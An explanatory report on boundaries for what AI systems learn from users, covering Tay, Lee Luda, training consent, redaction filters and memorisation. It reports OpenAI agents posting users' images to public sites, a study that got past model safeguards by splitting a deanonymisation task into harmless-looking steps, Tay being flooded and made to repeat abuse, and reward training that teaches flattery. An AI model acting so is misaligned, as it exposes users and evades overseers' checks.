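# Boundaries on What AI Systems May Learn or Reproduce from User Interactions

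## What does it mean to limit what an AI system learns from its users?

User interaction data consists of the messages people type to an AI system, the files they upload, and the answers they correct, accept or rate. Developers feed much of this data back into their systems to improve them. A boundary is a stated limit on which of this data, or which behaviour, a system may absorb, store or reproduce. Some boundaries keep private facts from reaching strangers, and others keep users from teaching a system to behave badly. Two chatbots, Microsoft's Tay and the Korean Lee Luda, went wrong because they lacked such boundaries.

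### Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. The company already ran a chatbot in China, XiaoIce, with about 40 million users, and wanted to know whether a similar one would work in a very different culture. According to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019), engineers had trained Tay on anonymised public data and lines by professional comedians, and planned for it to learn more language patterns from the people who talked to it. Fortune (2016) reported at the launch that Tay would also record conversations to tailor its speech to each person.

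A few hours after Tay's launch, someone on the message board 4chan posted a link to its account and urged others to flood it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language. The attackers freely used Tay's "repeat after me" function, which made it post whatever a user dictated. But Tay also produced abuse that nobody had dictated. When one user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered, "Ricky Gervais learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler, the inventor of atheism." Within 16 hours it had posted more than 95,000 tweets, many of them abusive, and Microsoft suspended the account.

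IEEE Spectrum took the Gervais reply as a sign that Tay had learned from its attackers. That is likely, but one reply is not enough to confirm it. The public text used to build Tay may have contained similar sentences, and Microsoft's apology did not explain the mechanism. Whether Tay was echoing users or had learned from them affects the remedy, because removing the repeat function would have stopped the echoing immediately but would not have removed phrases Tay had already learned.

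In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), the apology it published two days after the launch, Microsoft said that its staff had built filters, run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested the bot, but had still made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, considered this a weak excuse. They argued that when software changes in response to its users, its makers can't trace an error back to the code as they can with conventional software, which stays fixed after release, and so should expect behaviour they did not foresee. They wanted people to monitor Tay closely enough that no offensive tweet reached the public, above all on the first day. At Tay's pace of about 6,000 tweets an hour, this would have taken some 17 people reading without a break at ten seconds a tweet. Microsoft could have managed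 that for a day, but the approach would not be practical for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

### Lee Luda

The problems with the chatbot Lee Luda began well before its launch, with how its developer obtained the data. Scatter Lab, a startup in Seoul, ran two apps, Text At and Science of Love, that analyzed people's relationships using conversations they submitted from KakaoTalk, South Korea's main messaging service. The company used these conversations to build a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student and released it on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020. More than 750,000 people talked with it in about three weeks. Users complained of hateful remarks about sexual minorities and disabled people. The bot also disclosed names, addresses and bank account numbers, which *Kakao hit for mishandling customer data* (Kim, 2021) reported was how the source of the data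 was discovered. According to the timeline in Oh's *Navigating Gendered Anthropomorphism in AI Ethics*, Scatter Lab first defended the service and then suspended it on 11 January 2021.

Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), opened an investigation the next day and decided the case on 28 April. Its findings appear in English in the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*. Scatter Lab had trained its model on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 users without deleting or encrypting the names, phone numbers and addresses in them. It had also put 100 million messages from women in their twenties into a response database and programmed the bot to answer by picking one, so strangers received word-for-word copies of what those women had written to friends and partners.

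Because this bot picks its replies from stored sentences, it can leak an address without having memorised anything. Its disclosures are therefore strong evidence that keeping raw text within a system's reach is dangerous, but weak evidence of how much a model retains from training.

Scatter Lab argued that users had consented because the terms they accepted at login mentioned "New Service Development". The commission held that nobody could have foreseen a chatbot from those words, and that the company had used the messages beyond the purpose it collected them for. It found eight violations and imposed penalties of 103.3 million won (about $92,900), or about 15 cents for each person whose chats the company had used. The chairman, Yoon Jong-in, acknowledged that even the experts had disagreed.

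Users also sued Scatter Lab, and the Seoul Eastern District Court ruled for a group of them on 12 June 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *South Korea*. The court rejected the arguments that the company had sufficiently pseudonymised the data, meaning that it had replaced or removed what identifies people directly, and that the training counted as scientific research, which needs no consent. Lee (2025), in *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*, put the awards at 100,000 to 400,000 won a person. Only the plaintiffs receive them, but paying the lowest award to all 600,000 users would cost almost 600 times the regulator's penalty. Scatter Lab appealed. Legislators have since created a lawful basis for using personal information in AI development in the public interest, according to PIPC's *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National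 Assembly* (2026).

### How one message can change a system

A language model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that a computer combines with an input text to calculate an output. Training means adjusting those numbers. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software then picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation.

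In pre-training, the first large-scale stage, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its weights so that, at each position, the token that actually came next becomes more probable. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* puts the scale at trillions of tokens and lists information from users among the sources. In post-training, the model then learns to converse, follow instructions and meet preferences. One method, supervised fine-tuning, applies much the same arithmetic to a far smaller set of example conversations, so that the model learns to imitate the answers in them.

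Another method, reinforcement learning, can work from judgements of quality and doesn't need text to imitate, as fine-tuning does. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a separate reward model to give the preferred answer the higher score. The main model then produces its own answers, the reward model or some other signal scores them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable.

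Suppose a woman types to an assistant: "My sister Hana's cancer scan has moved to 3 May. Write her a cheerful note." Developers may copy the exchange into a fine-tuning set. Training then makes its tokens, including "Hana" and "cancer", slightly more probable. Usually the model can't reproduce a single message, but occasionally it can, and then anyone who uses the model might receive it. OpenAI improves ChatGPT by training it further on people's conversations unless they opt out, according to the company's *How your data is used to improve model performance*.

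The assistant might instead offer two drafts, and the woman might pick the more reassuring one. Her choice becomes a preference label, a record of the prompt, the two drafts and the winner. A reward model trained on many such labels will score reassuring notes above accurate ones. The main model then drafts new notes, and training uses the scores as a reward signal to shift its weights towards whatever scores well. Developers can also take the signal directly from her, from a thumbs-up or from the fact that she sent the draft unedited. A system can learn to flatter people this way without revealing anything private. OpenAI lets people who have opted out of training still choose to send feedback, so opting out of one way of learning from users does not by itself prevent the others.

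The system may also write a note, such as "has a sister, Hana, who is in cancer treatment", store it with the woman's account and insert it into her later conversations. This is called persistent memory, and it doesn't change the model's weights. An engineer can remove the fact from persistent memory by deleting the note. Removing a fact from the weights is far harder.

Finally, the message is part of the current conversation. The software gives the model the earlier turns each time it calculates a reply, so the assistant can use Hana's name five replies later without any training. That influence ends with the conversation unless someone saves the text. While a ChatGPT chat remains temporary, OpenAI keeps it out of the user's history, creates no memories from it and does not use it to improve models.

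Tay's repeat function worked entirely within the current conversation. Lee Luda's response database resembled a persistent memory, but Scatter Lab had compiled it from many people's chats and opened it to every user, so it does not fit neatly into any of these routes.

### The parts of a usable boundary

A boundary must be clear enough that people can tell whether a company has broken it. A promise to respect users' privacy is too vague for that, as was Scatter Lab's phrase "New Service Development." The details Scatter Lab left open make up most of what a usable rule must specify.

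A limit on learning must specify whose data it covers. The person who uploaded a KakaoTalk conversation had at least accepted some terms, but their chat partner, as Kim and Oh both point out, had agreed to nothing. Hana is in the same position as the chat partner in the example above. Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021) reports that Scatter Lab also collected data from about 200,000 children under 14 without asking their parents. The limit must also name the content or behaviour it covers, since some kinds need stricter treatment. Jo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* lists processing information about people's sexual lives without separate consent as one of the eight violations. For Tay, the limit would have had to name abuse of groups of people.

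The rule must also specify how the system may learn from the data and for what purpose, because a user may accept a stored memory but refuse training, or accept training for one product only. It also needs a time limit. Jo reports that Scatter Lab kept the data of people who had closed their accounts, and neither destroyed nor separated the data of users inactive for over a year. If the rule covers only stored text, a model trained on that text can stay in use. The Korean regulator later acted on models too, ordering the payment company Alipay in January 2025 to erase one built on unlawfully obtained data, according to IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles*.

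A rule must also state what the assistant may reveal, and to whom. It may be reasonable for the assistant to tell the woman about her sister's scan, but not to tell her neighbour. Finally, the rule needs a test of compliance, since without one it only states an intention. In January 2021, Scatter Lab said it had already removed names, emails, and all digits and Latin letters, as Asia Economy's *"Irooda Personal Information Leak... Data Must Be Disposed" Petition* reported. The regulator found no such measures in the model's training. A filter that deleted every digit should also have kept bank account numbers out of the bot's answers.

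A rule with all these parts, for an imaginary writing assistant, could run as follows:

> We may copy conversations into this assistant's fine-tuning set if they come from adults who have switched on "help improve the assistant". We use the copies only to improve this assistant's drafts. Before copying, we mask the names, contact details and health details of everyone mentioned, whether or not they use the service. We may train the reward model on the same adults' ratings, but we discard ratings that favour abuse of a group of people. We do not create stored memories. We delete the copied text and ratings after 90 days and retire any model trained on them within two years. The assistant may repeat a personal detail only to the person who typed it, in the same conversation. Before each release, testers send 1,000 messages with invented names and telephone numbers through the same intake, then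 try to extract those details. They also use 200 test accounts to try to teach the assistant abuse. We cancel the release if any invented detail comes out, or if the new version gives abusive replies to 5,000 ordinary questions more often than the current version does.

The figures are arbitrary, but an outsider could check them. If none of the 1,000 invented records (known as canaries) leaks, the true leakage rate for similar records could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The rule of thumb for this upper limit is three divided by the number of independent trials. At that rate, 1,800 records would leak among 600,000 people with one each. This limit applies only to the prompts the testers tried.

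### Limits on intake and limits on output

Some clauses in this rule govern what enters the system, and others govern what may leave it. Tay shows why developers need both. According to BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi*, Microsoft sources said the bot had some filters for vulgarity. The sentence about Gervais and Hitler contains no vulgar word, so such a filter would let it through. If the attackers had taught Tay to talk like that, a limit on intake, such as a refusal to learn from accounts that were flooding it with abuse, would have kept the pattern out. But that limit would not have affected the repeat function, because a bot can echo a sentence without training, so only a check on the output could have caught what Tay repeated.

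The same is true of personal data. A good output filter might have stopped Lee Luda from telling strangers an address, but it could not have supplied the missing consent. It also would not have covered the 1,431 messages, containing 22 first names and 34 locations, that Scatter Lab had posted on the code-sharing site GitHub, because those never passed through the chatbot. Masking software that removes every name and number at intake will still let through a sentence such as "she works nights at the bakery under our flat", from which a neighbour could identify the woman. A check on the output gives the developer a second chance to catch it.

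Strict output limits can also block a good deal of ordinary conversation. Zo, the bot that Microsoft released some months after Tay, shut down conversations about politics and religion and left if the user persisted. Miller and colleagues preferred a design that does not show generated speech to the public. Their example was Candid, a social network whose software learned from users' posts only to score them, and withheld those past a cut-off. Attackers could still mislead such software, but at worst it would wrongly block a post or let an abusive one through.

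## Which conversations are used for training, and can personal details be removed first?

The rule for the imaginary writing assistant allowed training only on conversations from adults who had turned on a setting. The large American developers mostly train on a consumer's chats instead unless that person opts out. Some say they remove names and contact details before training. How well these practices protect people depends on how many users make a real choice and how many personal details the removal misses.

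### What six developers' policies allow

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compares what Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI tell their chatbot users. By some estimates, these companies hold nearly 90 per cent of the American chatbot market. The Stanford University researchers started from each company's main privacy policy and followed its links. They then opened an account with each chatbot and collected any further documents they found during sign-up or in the settings. This gave them 28 documents, six of them from OpenAI.

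They labeled passages in these documents using a shared coding scheme so that the documents could be compared. Most of the labels came from the California Consumer Privacy Act, which all six companies must follow, and some came from the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. They added others for topics that neither law addresses directly, such as training data. They coded by hand, and a second person checked each coder's work. All the policies except Anthropic's date from May 2025. The method shows what companies disclose, which may be more or less than what they do.

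The main finding is that all six companies appear to train on consumer chats by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose privacy policy does not mention AI training. The researchers relied on a notice inside Amazon's Nova chatbot warning that the company might use interactions to improve its services, "including AI models". Their summary table lists Amazon's default as "not specified".

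OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic let users opt out of having their chats used for training, while Meta offered no clear way to do so. The study is inconsistent about Google: its text groups Google with Meta, but its table lists an opt-out. Some companies also train on data from their other products. Microsoft listed Bing, MSN and interactions with its ads as training sources. Meta listed posts, photos and captions, but not private messages.

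Companies varied widely in how long they kept chats. Google kept Gemini chats for 18 months unless the user chose three or 36 months. If human reviewers had read a chat, Google kept it for three years, disconnected from the user's account. Meta said only that it kept information for as long as it needed it. King and colleagues' table lists Amazon, Meta and OpenAI as keeping chats indefinitely, but their text says all six companies appear to keep some chats indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations and quality checks.

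The researchers also concluded that four of the six companies appear to train on children's chats. Only Google said that it does, and only for teenagers who opt in. The researchers inferred that Amazon, Meta and OpenAI probably do too, because they accept users from the age of 13 and mention no separate treatment for them. Microsoft said it excluded signed-in users under 18. Anthropic accepts no one under 18 but did not check ages, so a 15-year-old who claims to be an adult gets an adult's settings. Since then, OpenAI has let parents manage the training setting on a teenager's linked account.

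### OpenAI's settings in late 2026

According to *Data controls in ChatGPT*, OpenAI still trains by default on chats from personal accounts, including the paid Plus and Pro plans. Users can switch off the setting "Improve the model for everyone" and keep their chat history. By default, OpenAI does not train on what people type in business, education and healthcare workspaces, or on what programmers send through its API. King and colleagues found the same split across the industry. The default therefore depends on the kind of account rather than on whether the user pays.

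OpenAI's main training setting does not cover everything a person does with its products. Voice mode has its own setting, as does Codex, the coding agent, for the surrounding files and context it works with. Someone who uses ChatGPT without signing in must opt out separately in each browser. If someone who has opted out gives a rating, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. OpenAI may also use content from sessions under its Trusted Access programmes, which support sensitive work such as cybersecurity, to strengthen its safeguards against misuse, regardless of the main setting.

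OpenAI promises not to train on new conversations after a user opts out, but it makes no such promise about older ones.

### Anthropic's change of August 2025

Until 2025 Anthropic, unlike the other five companies, trained on a consumer's chats with its assistant, Claude, only if that person had explicitly opted in. In *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), published on 28 August, Anthropic said it was "now giving users the choice" to let it use their data. King and colleagues described the same change as a switch to training by default with an opt-out. So did Wheeler (2025) in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, written for a project that tracks changes in companies' terms.

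Both descriptions are partly right. New users met the choice during sign-up, and existing users in a pop-up window. The announcement gave existing users until 8 October to decide, after which they had to make a selection to keep using Claude, so Anthropic did not enrol anyone who had never seen the question. But Tom's Guide's *Claude AI will start training on your data soon* reported that the window had a large blue "Accept" button, which opted people in unless they switched off a smaller toggle. Someone who clicked the button to get back to work may have agreed to training without thinking about it.

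The change covered the Free, Pro and Max plans, and Claude Code when people used it through those accounts. It did not cover Claude for Work, the government and education versions, or the API. It applied to new chats and to old ones that a user resumed. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* explains that the company may use the entire related conversation. If someone returns to a two-year-old discussion of a divorce to ask one more question, the whole discussion may therefore be used for training.

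Anthropic also extended how long it keeps data from people who allow training. It now holds their new and resumed chats and coding sessions for five years, compared with 30 days for everyone else. It also keeps feedback for five years, whatever the person's training setting. When a user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, Anthropic stores the whole conversation, removes its link to the user's ID, and may train on it. As with ChatGPT, rating an answer allows training on that conversation even if the user has refused training.

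Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* explains what happens when someone withdraws permission for training. Suppose a woman allows training in March, Anthropic starts training a model in May, and she switches the setting off in June. Her chats from March to May stay in the May run and in the model it produces. Anthropic will not use them in a run that starts in September, even though it still stores them, and will not use anything she types after June. Its setting therefore covers more than OpenAI's, which applies only to new conversations. Deleting a single chat also keeps it out of future training, but neither step removes what a finished model has learned.

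For safety, Anthropic may use conversations flagged by its automated checks to train the models that enforce its rules, regardless of the user's training setting. It does not use incognito chats for training that improves Claude, even when the setting is on. It also excludes raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, unless the user has copied it into the chat.

### The case for and against opt-out consent

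Developers defend training on chats by default mainly by citing its benefits. Anthropic said that chats would help it detect scams and abuse, flag fewer harmless conversations by mistake, and improve Claude's coding and reasoning. Microsoft argued that more varied conversations would help its models serve regional languages and cultures. This argument has a reasonable statistical basis, because a company that trains only on the chats of people who opt in gets a small sample dominated by enthusiasts, and its models may serve everyone else worse. But neither company quantified the benefits in these statements, so readers cannot weigh them against the loss of privacy.

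The main objection is that most people leave settings as they find them. If 5 in every 100 users change the setting, whatever the default, the company trains on the chats of 95 people with an opt-out and 5 with an opt-in. The company's choice of default decides for the other 90, who would not change the setting either way. King and colleagues argue that this is not consent, particularly since a conversation draws more out of people than a search box does. They also object to the name of OpenAI's switch, "Improve the model for everyone", because turning it off sounds selfish.

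How developers treat businesses strengthens this objection. Developers leave customers' data out of training unless they opt in when those customers have lawyers and can take a large contract elsewhere. A developer could reply that it can do this only because consumers supply the conversations it needs. If so, consumers are giving up some of their privacy so that businesses can keep theirs, and the developer should tell them so.

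In Europe, companies often do not rely on consent. In the study, every developer that referred to the GDPR claimed a "legitimate interest", a legal ground that lets an organisation process personal data without asking the people concerned, provided that its interest outweighs their rights. Neither an opt-in nor an opt-out default obtains consent from people who appear only in someone else's chat, such as Hana, the sister in the earlier example.

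Anthropic had already decided to interrupt every user with a pop-up and require an answer, so it could have made the choice fairer by offering "yes" and "no" as buttons of the same size, with neither selected. Users would still have needed only one click. Anthropic would probably have received fewer chats, but they would have come from people who had decided to share them.

### How a redaction filter works

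Once a developer has chosen which conversations to use, it can try to remove the personal details. It usually starts by detaching the text from the account that produced it. This leaves any personal details in the messages themselves, which the developer has to find and redact. King and colleagues found that, in the policies of May 2025, only Microsoft listed specific kinds of detail it removed from chats before training. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model for masking personal details in text, and said that it used a fine-tuned version internally.

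Older tools search for patterns, which works for email addresses because they all contain an "@", but not for a word like "Jordan", which could be a person or a country. Privacy Filter uses the words on both sides to distinguish such meanings. OpenAI built it from a language model trained to predict the next token, replacing the final layer with one that labels each token, a method called token classification. The model labels the whole text in one pass, without generating new text. It is small enough to run on a user's own machine, so people can mask a document before sending it anywhere.

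The labels cover eight categories: names of private individuals, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. A name or an address often spans several tokens, so each category has four labels to show whether a token begins a detail, continues it, ends it, or is the whole of it. One more label marks tokens that are not personal, for a total of 33.

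Span decoding chooses the highest-scoring sequence of labels that fit together, because choosing the most probable label for each token separately can produce a sequence that makes no sense. Suppose the text contains "Maya Chen". For "Maya", the model gives a probability of 0.6 to "begins a name", 0.3 to "is a whole name" and 0.1 to "not personal". For "Chen", it gives 0.5 to "not personal", 0.45 to "ends a name" and 0.05 to "is a whole name". The most probable labels, taken separately, produce a name that begins and never ends. Of the sequences that fit together in this simplified example, "begins" followed by "ends" scores highest, at 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27, so the software masks both words. The next highest, "whole name" followed by "not personal", scores 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and would leave "Chen" in the text. OpenAI uses a standard method, the Viterbi algorithm, to find the best sequence without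 listing them all.

In OpenAI's example, an email about a product launch, the filter replaced both people's names and the sender's email address and phone number with placeholders. It also masked the launch date and a project file number, which are hardly personal details. This is a typical drawback of redaction, because a model trained on the masked email learns less about how people discuss schedules.

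### How much the filter misses

The filter's recall is the share of personal details it finds, and its precision is the share of what it masks that is actually personal. On the public benchmark PII-Masking-300k, OpenAI measured a recall of 98.04 per cent and a precision of 94.04 per cent.

At a recall of 98.04 per cent, the filter would mask 980,400 out of a million personal details and miss about 19,600. At a precision of 94.04 per cent, it would also mask about 62,000 passages that it should have left alone. OpenAI found errors in the benchmark's labels, and after correcting them it measured a precision of 96.79 per cent and a recall of 98.08 per cent. At those rates, the number of wrongly masked passages falls to about 32,500, but the number of missed details falls only slightly, to about 19,200.

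A conversation often contains several personal details. If a chat has ten, and the filter misses each independently at the original rate, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.9804¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. In practice the misses are unlikely to be independent. OpenAI warns that the filter may miss uncommon identifiers and that its accuracy may vary between languages and naming conventions. It would then protect people with common English names better than average, and people whose names were rare in its training data worse than average.

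Developers can set the filter to mask a passage on weaker evidence, so that it misses fewer names but removes more harmless text, perhaps including the names in a question about history. Favouring recall makes sense for a training set built from private conversations, because a missed name may harm someone who has no idea that the company holds it, while masking a harmless sentence loses only a little training material.

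All these figures assume that the benchmark rates carry over to real chats, and OpenAI's own results suggest they may not. On one specialised task, the filter's F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number, was 54 per cent before further training on examples from that field and 96 per cent afterwards. If precision and recall were equal at the lower score, the filter would have missed 460,000 details in a million. OpenAI's internal version has had extra training and may do better on chats than the released one. OpenAI says that Privacy Filter is not an anonymisation tool, and recommends human review for legal, medical and financial text.

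Even a filter that made no mistakes would leave many personal details in the data, because it removes only what its categories cover. None of the eight categories covers health, religion or sexuality. The message about Hana would become "My sister NAME's cancer scan has moved to DATE. Write her a cheerful note." The mention of cancer stays in the training set, along with the fact that the writer has a sister. Adding a health category would help in this case, but it would also remove much of what a model needs to answer medical questions well.

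### How text without names can identify someone

Details that are harmless one at a time can identify a person in combination. In a city of 200,000 people, a writer who mentions that she is a woman could be any of about 100,000. If she also says that she is a nurse, and one woman in a hundred there is a nurse, 1,000 candidates remain. If she mentions her twins, and one in 50 of these nurses has twins, 20 remain. If she adds that she moved to the city last year, and one in 20 of those did, only one candidate is left, although she has not given a name, address or date. The calculation assumes that the details are unrelated, but it shows how quickly a long chat can reduce the number of candidates.

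This used to protect people in practice, because somebody had to do the searching. Language models can now do it with little effort. Tianshi Li tested this in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), using interviews that Anthropic had published after removing identifying details. An AI interviewer had asked professionals, including 125 scientists, how they used AI at work. Li chose 24 interviews in which scientists discussed particular research and gave them to ordinary commercial models that could search the web. The models linked six of the 24 to specific published works, and therefore to their authors. In some cases this pointed to one person. Li got around the models' safeguards by splitting the task into steps that each looked harmless.

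Scientists are easy to identify because they publish descriptions of their work under their own names. *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka et al., 2026) tested the same idea on members of online forums. Its system used a language model to extract revealing details from a person's posts, searched a second collection of profiles for similar ones, and had a model compare the best candidates. One test involved matching accounts on the forum Hacker News to LinkedIn profiles, and others involved matching Reddit accounts belonging to the same person. At its best, the system found 68 per cent of the true matches, and nine in ten of its answers were correct. The best older method, which used no language model, found almost none at that level of accuracy.

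These rates probably overstate the danger for a single short chat, because a forum account may hold years of posts. They are more relevant to a developer that keeps five years of someone's conversations, unless it unlinks those conversations from each other as well as from the account. An attacker would also need access to the text, which some workers have but outsiders normally don't. King and colleagues cite a 2025 Business Insider investigation in which contractors who reviewed chats for Meta said they routinely saw identifying information. The reporters identified at least one person from chats the contractors shared.

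### The images OpenAI's agents posted online

Training data can also leave a company by accident. On 25 September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had posted ChatGPT users' images to public image-hosting sites. It added the case to *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, its running account of harm its models have done outside the company. The agents were working in OpenAI's research environment and sent out training and evaluation data while using other companies' services. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reported that most of this data did not come from users, but that OpenAI had so far found 53 instances involving images users had provided.

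News outlets described these users' consent differently. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026) reported that they had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI models posted user images online in latest security episode*, wrote that the data was eligible because they had not opted out. Mills's wording is safer given OpenAI's default, because it also covers people who never looked at the setting. Agreeing to training does not imply consent to publication, which OpenAI itself called "not an appropriate use of this data".

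OpenAI had taken the precautions it describes for all such data. It removes account details before training, then uses a version of Privacy Filter to strip out names, contact details and account numbers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites*). But the version of the filter that OpenAI released works on text and could not hide a face or a living room in a photograph. Microsoft told users in its 2025 policy that it tried to blur faces in images. OpenAI would not say whether the leaked images showed real people or were AI-generated, so outsiders cannot judge how much they revealed. Three people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that personal details might survive the process and leak (*OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*, The Jerusalem Post).

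The links to the images were unlisted, so people were unlikely to find them by searching, but anyone with a link could open it. OpenAI worked with the hosting companies to take down most of the images and was still trying to remove the rest when it disclosed the incident. It would not say when the agents had posted them, only that this happened before it introduced new safeguards, which include monitoring and tests of whether data can escape from its systems. It expected its review of the agents' past activity to take months.

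OpenAI also said that it could not link the images to user accounts. This protects users from anyone who finds an image, but it leaves the company without an obvious way to warn them. A developer that removes account details should therefore plan for leaks in which it can't notify the people affected. Storing less data, for less time, helps in a way that better masking does not, because an image the company has already deleted can't leak from its training data.

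### Learning from summaries instead of chats

A developer can learn a lot from conversations without training on them. In December 2024 Anthropic published a system for this called Clio, which Tamkin and colleagues describe in *Clio: Privacy-Preserving Insights into Real-World AI Use*. A language model first summarizes each conversation briefly, with instructions to leave out identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model gives each group a title and a description. Staff look at the groups instead of the chats. They see a group only if it contains enough different accounts and conversations, and another model checks the descriptions for private information before anyone reads them.

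To test whether the groups could be trusted, the researchers ran Clio on nearly 20,000 invented conversations whose topics they already knew, and it recovered the spread of topics with 94 per cent accuracy. They also ran it on a million real conversations with Claude and found that coding was among the most common uses. Clio also helped them catch misuse. In one case, it grouped accounts that were using similar prompts to produce search-engine spam, although no single conversation looked suspicious.

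Staff learn from Clio, but it doesn't change the model's weights, so to improve the model they still have to turn what they learn into training data. Suppose they see from one group of conversations that thousands of people ask for help with cheerful notes to sick relatives and complain that the drafts sound false. The developer could write, or have a model write, a few hundred invented requests of this kind with better answers, and train on those. The model would learn to write better notes without Hana's scan entering the training set. OpenAI says it already uses its own models to generate synthetic training data, partly to protect privacy.

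This approach has weaknesses. A model still has to process every raw conversation, so the developer must hold them at least temporarily. People who have refused training may also not expect their chats to be summarised. The minimum group size hides rare cases, including faults that affect only a few people. It may also fail to protect a group whose members have something in common. For example, if 50 employees of one factory all ask about the same chemical leak, a description of their chats reveals the leak without naming anyone. Tamkin and colleagues tested their safeguards experimentally, but unlike differential privacy, the safeguards set no mathematical limit on what one person's conversation can reveal. Invented examples are also limited by the developer's understanding of the problem. A summary might record that people found the notes false but omit the particular phrase that bothered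 them, which a model could have learned from the original chats.

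## How much of what users type does a trained model memorise?

Every redaction filter misses some personal details, and those details go into training with the rest of the conversation. In experiments, researchers have recovered anywhere from none to more than half of the records they planted in training data. The rate depends on how the developer uses the text in training, how often a detail appears and how close a match the researchers require.

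### Telling memorisation from a good guess

Suppose a model was trained on a woman's message that said "My sister Hana's cancer scan has moved to 3 May", and someone later prompts it with everything but the date. A model trained without that message would also write a date, and if it picked dates at random it would write 3 May about once in 365 attempts. If the first model writes 3 May half the time, guessing doesn't explain it. The model has memorised the message, which means it gives that training sequence a higher probability than general predictability explains. Extraction means getting the model to output a memorised sequence by prompting it. A model can memorise a sequence that nobody manages to extract, either because nobody finds the right prompt or because the probability, though raised, is still tiny.

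Researchers also have to decide how closely an output must match the training text, and many accept near-verbatim copies. They count the fewest single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other, divide by the length of the longer text, and often set the cut-off at 0.1. The sentence "My sister Hana's cancer scan has moved to 3 May." has 48 characters, so a version with "4 May" scores about 0.02 and counts as a copy, although the date is wrong. Researchers using a near-verbatim test can therefore count a leak when the output did not reveal the private fact.

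The most direct way to rule out guessing is to compare models trained on a text with models trained without it. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) did this for news stories, web pages and Wikipedia articles in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*. For each collection they trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of the documents, so about 100 models had trained on any given document and 300 had not. A document's counterfactual memorisation is the share of its tokens that the first group predicted correctly minus the share that the second group did. If the shares are 90 and 30 per cent, the score is 0.6.

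A news text printed in capitals scored 0.65. A stock-market notice scored only 0.04, because the collection held near-copies that differed in little more than the company's name, and a model could learn the wording from any of them. Reports of particular events often scored fairly high. A private message is more like these reports than like the notice, because nobody else has written it. The absolute scores are probably higher than commercial training would produce, because these models were trained on their data 60 times. Training 400 copies of a commercial model would be too expensive, so later studies use cheaper comparisons.

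### Canaries and the exposure score

Researchers can avoid much of this difficulty by planting a made-up secret in the training data. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) called such secrets canaries. In one experiment they added a single sentence, "My social security number is 078-05-1120", to five megabytes of financial news and trained a small model on it. When they typed the sentence as far as "078-", the model supplied the remaining digits. They had stopped training when the model predicted new text best, so training for too long was not the cause.

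To measure weaker traces, they defined a score called exposure. The tester draws the secret at random from a known set of possibilities, trains the model, and then ranks every possibility by the probability the model gives it. The score is

exposure = log₂(number of possibilities) − log₂(rank of the canary).

A nine-digit number has a billion possible values. If the canary ranks first among them by probability, its exposure is about 30, and if it ranks millionth, its exposure is about 10. Without memorisation, the canary is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, and its median exposure is 1. In one test the canary ranked first and was about 15 times as probable as the runner-up, which differed from it by one digit. The canary began with 2, but the most probable first digit after the opening words was 0. A user who let the model finish the sentence would therefore have missed the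 canary, though an attacker could have found it with a systematic search.

The study also includes a rare test on real users' text. Google trained Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish a sentence in an email, on the emails of millions of people. Carlini and colleagues inserted random word sequences into the training data, each between one and 10,000 times. They found no sign that the model memorised the rarest ones. Even after 10,000 insertions, the exposure was only about 10, far too low for their methods to extract the sequence. This is reassuring about one message among a billion, but less so about a phone number at the foot of every email a person sends, or about current assistants, which have far more weights than Smart Compose's millions.

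The design of the canary affects the result more than testers may expect. In *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), OpenAI researchers Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues fine-tuned the open model GPT-OSS-20B to sort queries from bank customers. They added 64 invented customers, each with a four-digit code that the model had to include in its answer. The customer's message also contained the code in some runs and had "[redacted]" in its place in others. The researchers always hid the code during testing.

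With 10,000 possible codes, the maximum exposure is 13.29. Median exposure stayed below 1.2 when the training messages showed the code, even after each canary had appeared 64 times, but reached the maximum by 16 appearances when the messages hid it. A model that can copy the code from the message can predict it without linking it to the customer, so training does not build that link. If the message lacks the code, the model can predict it only by storing the link.

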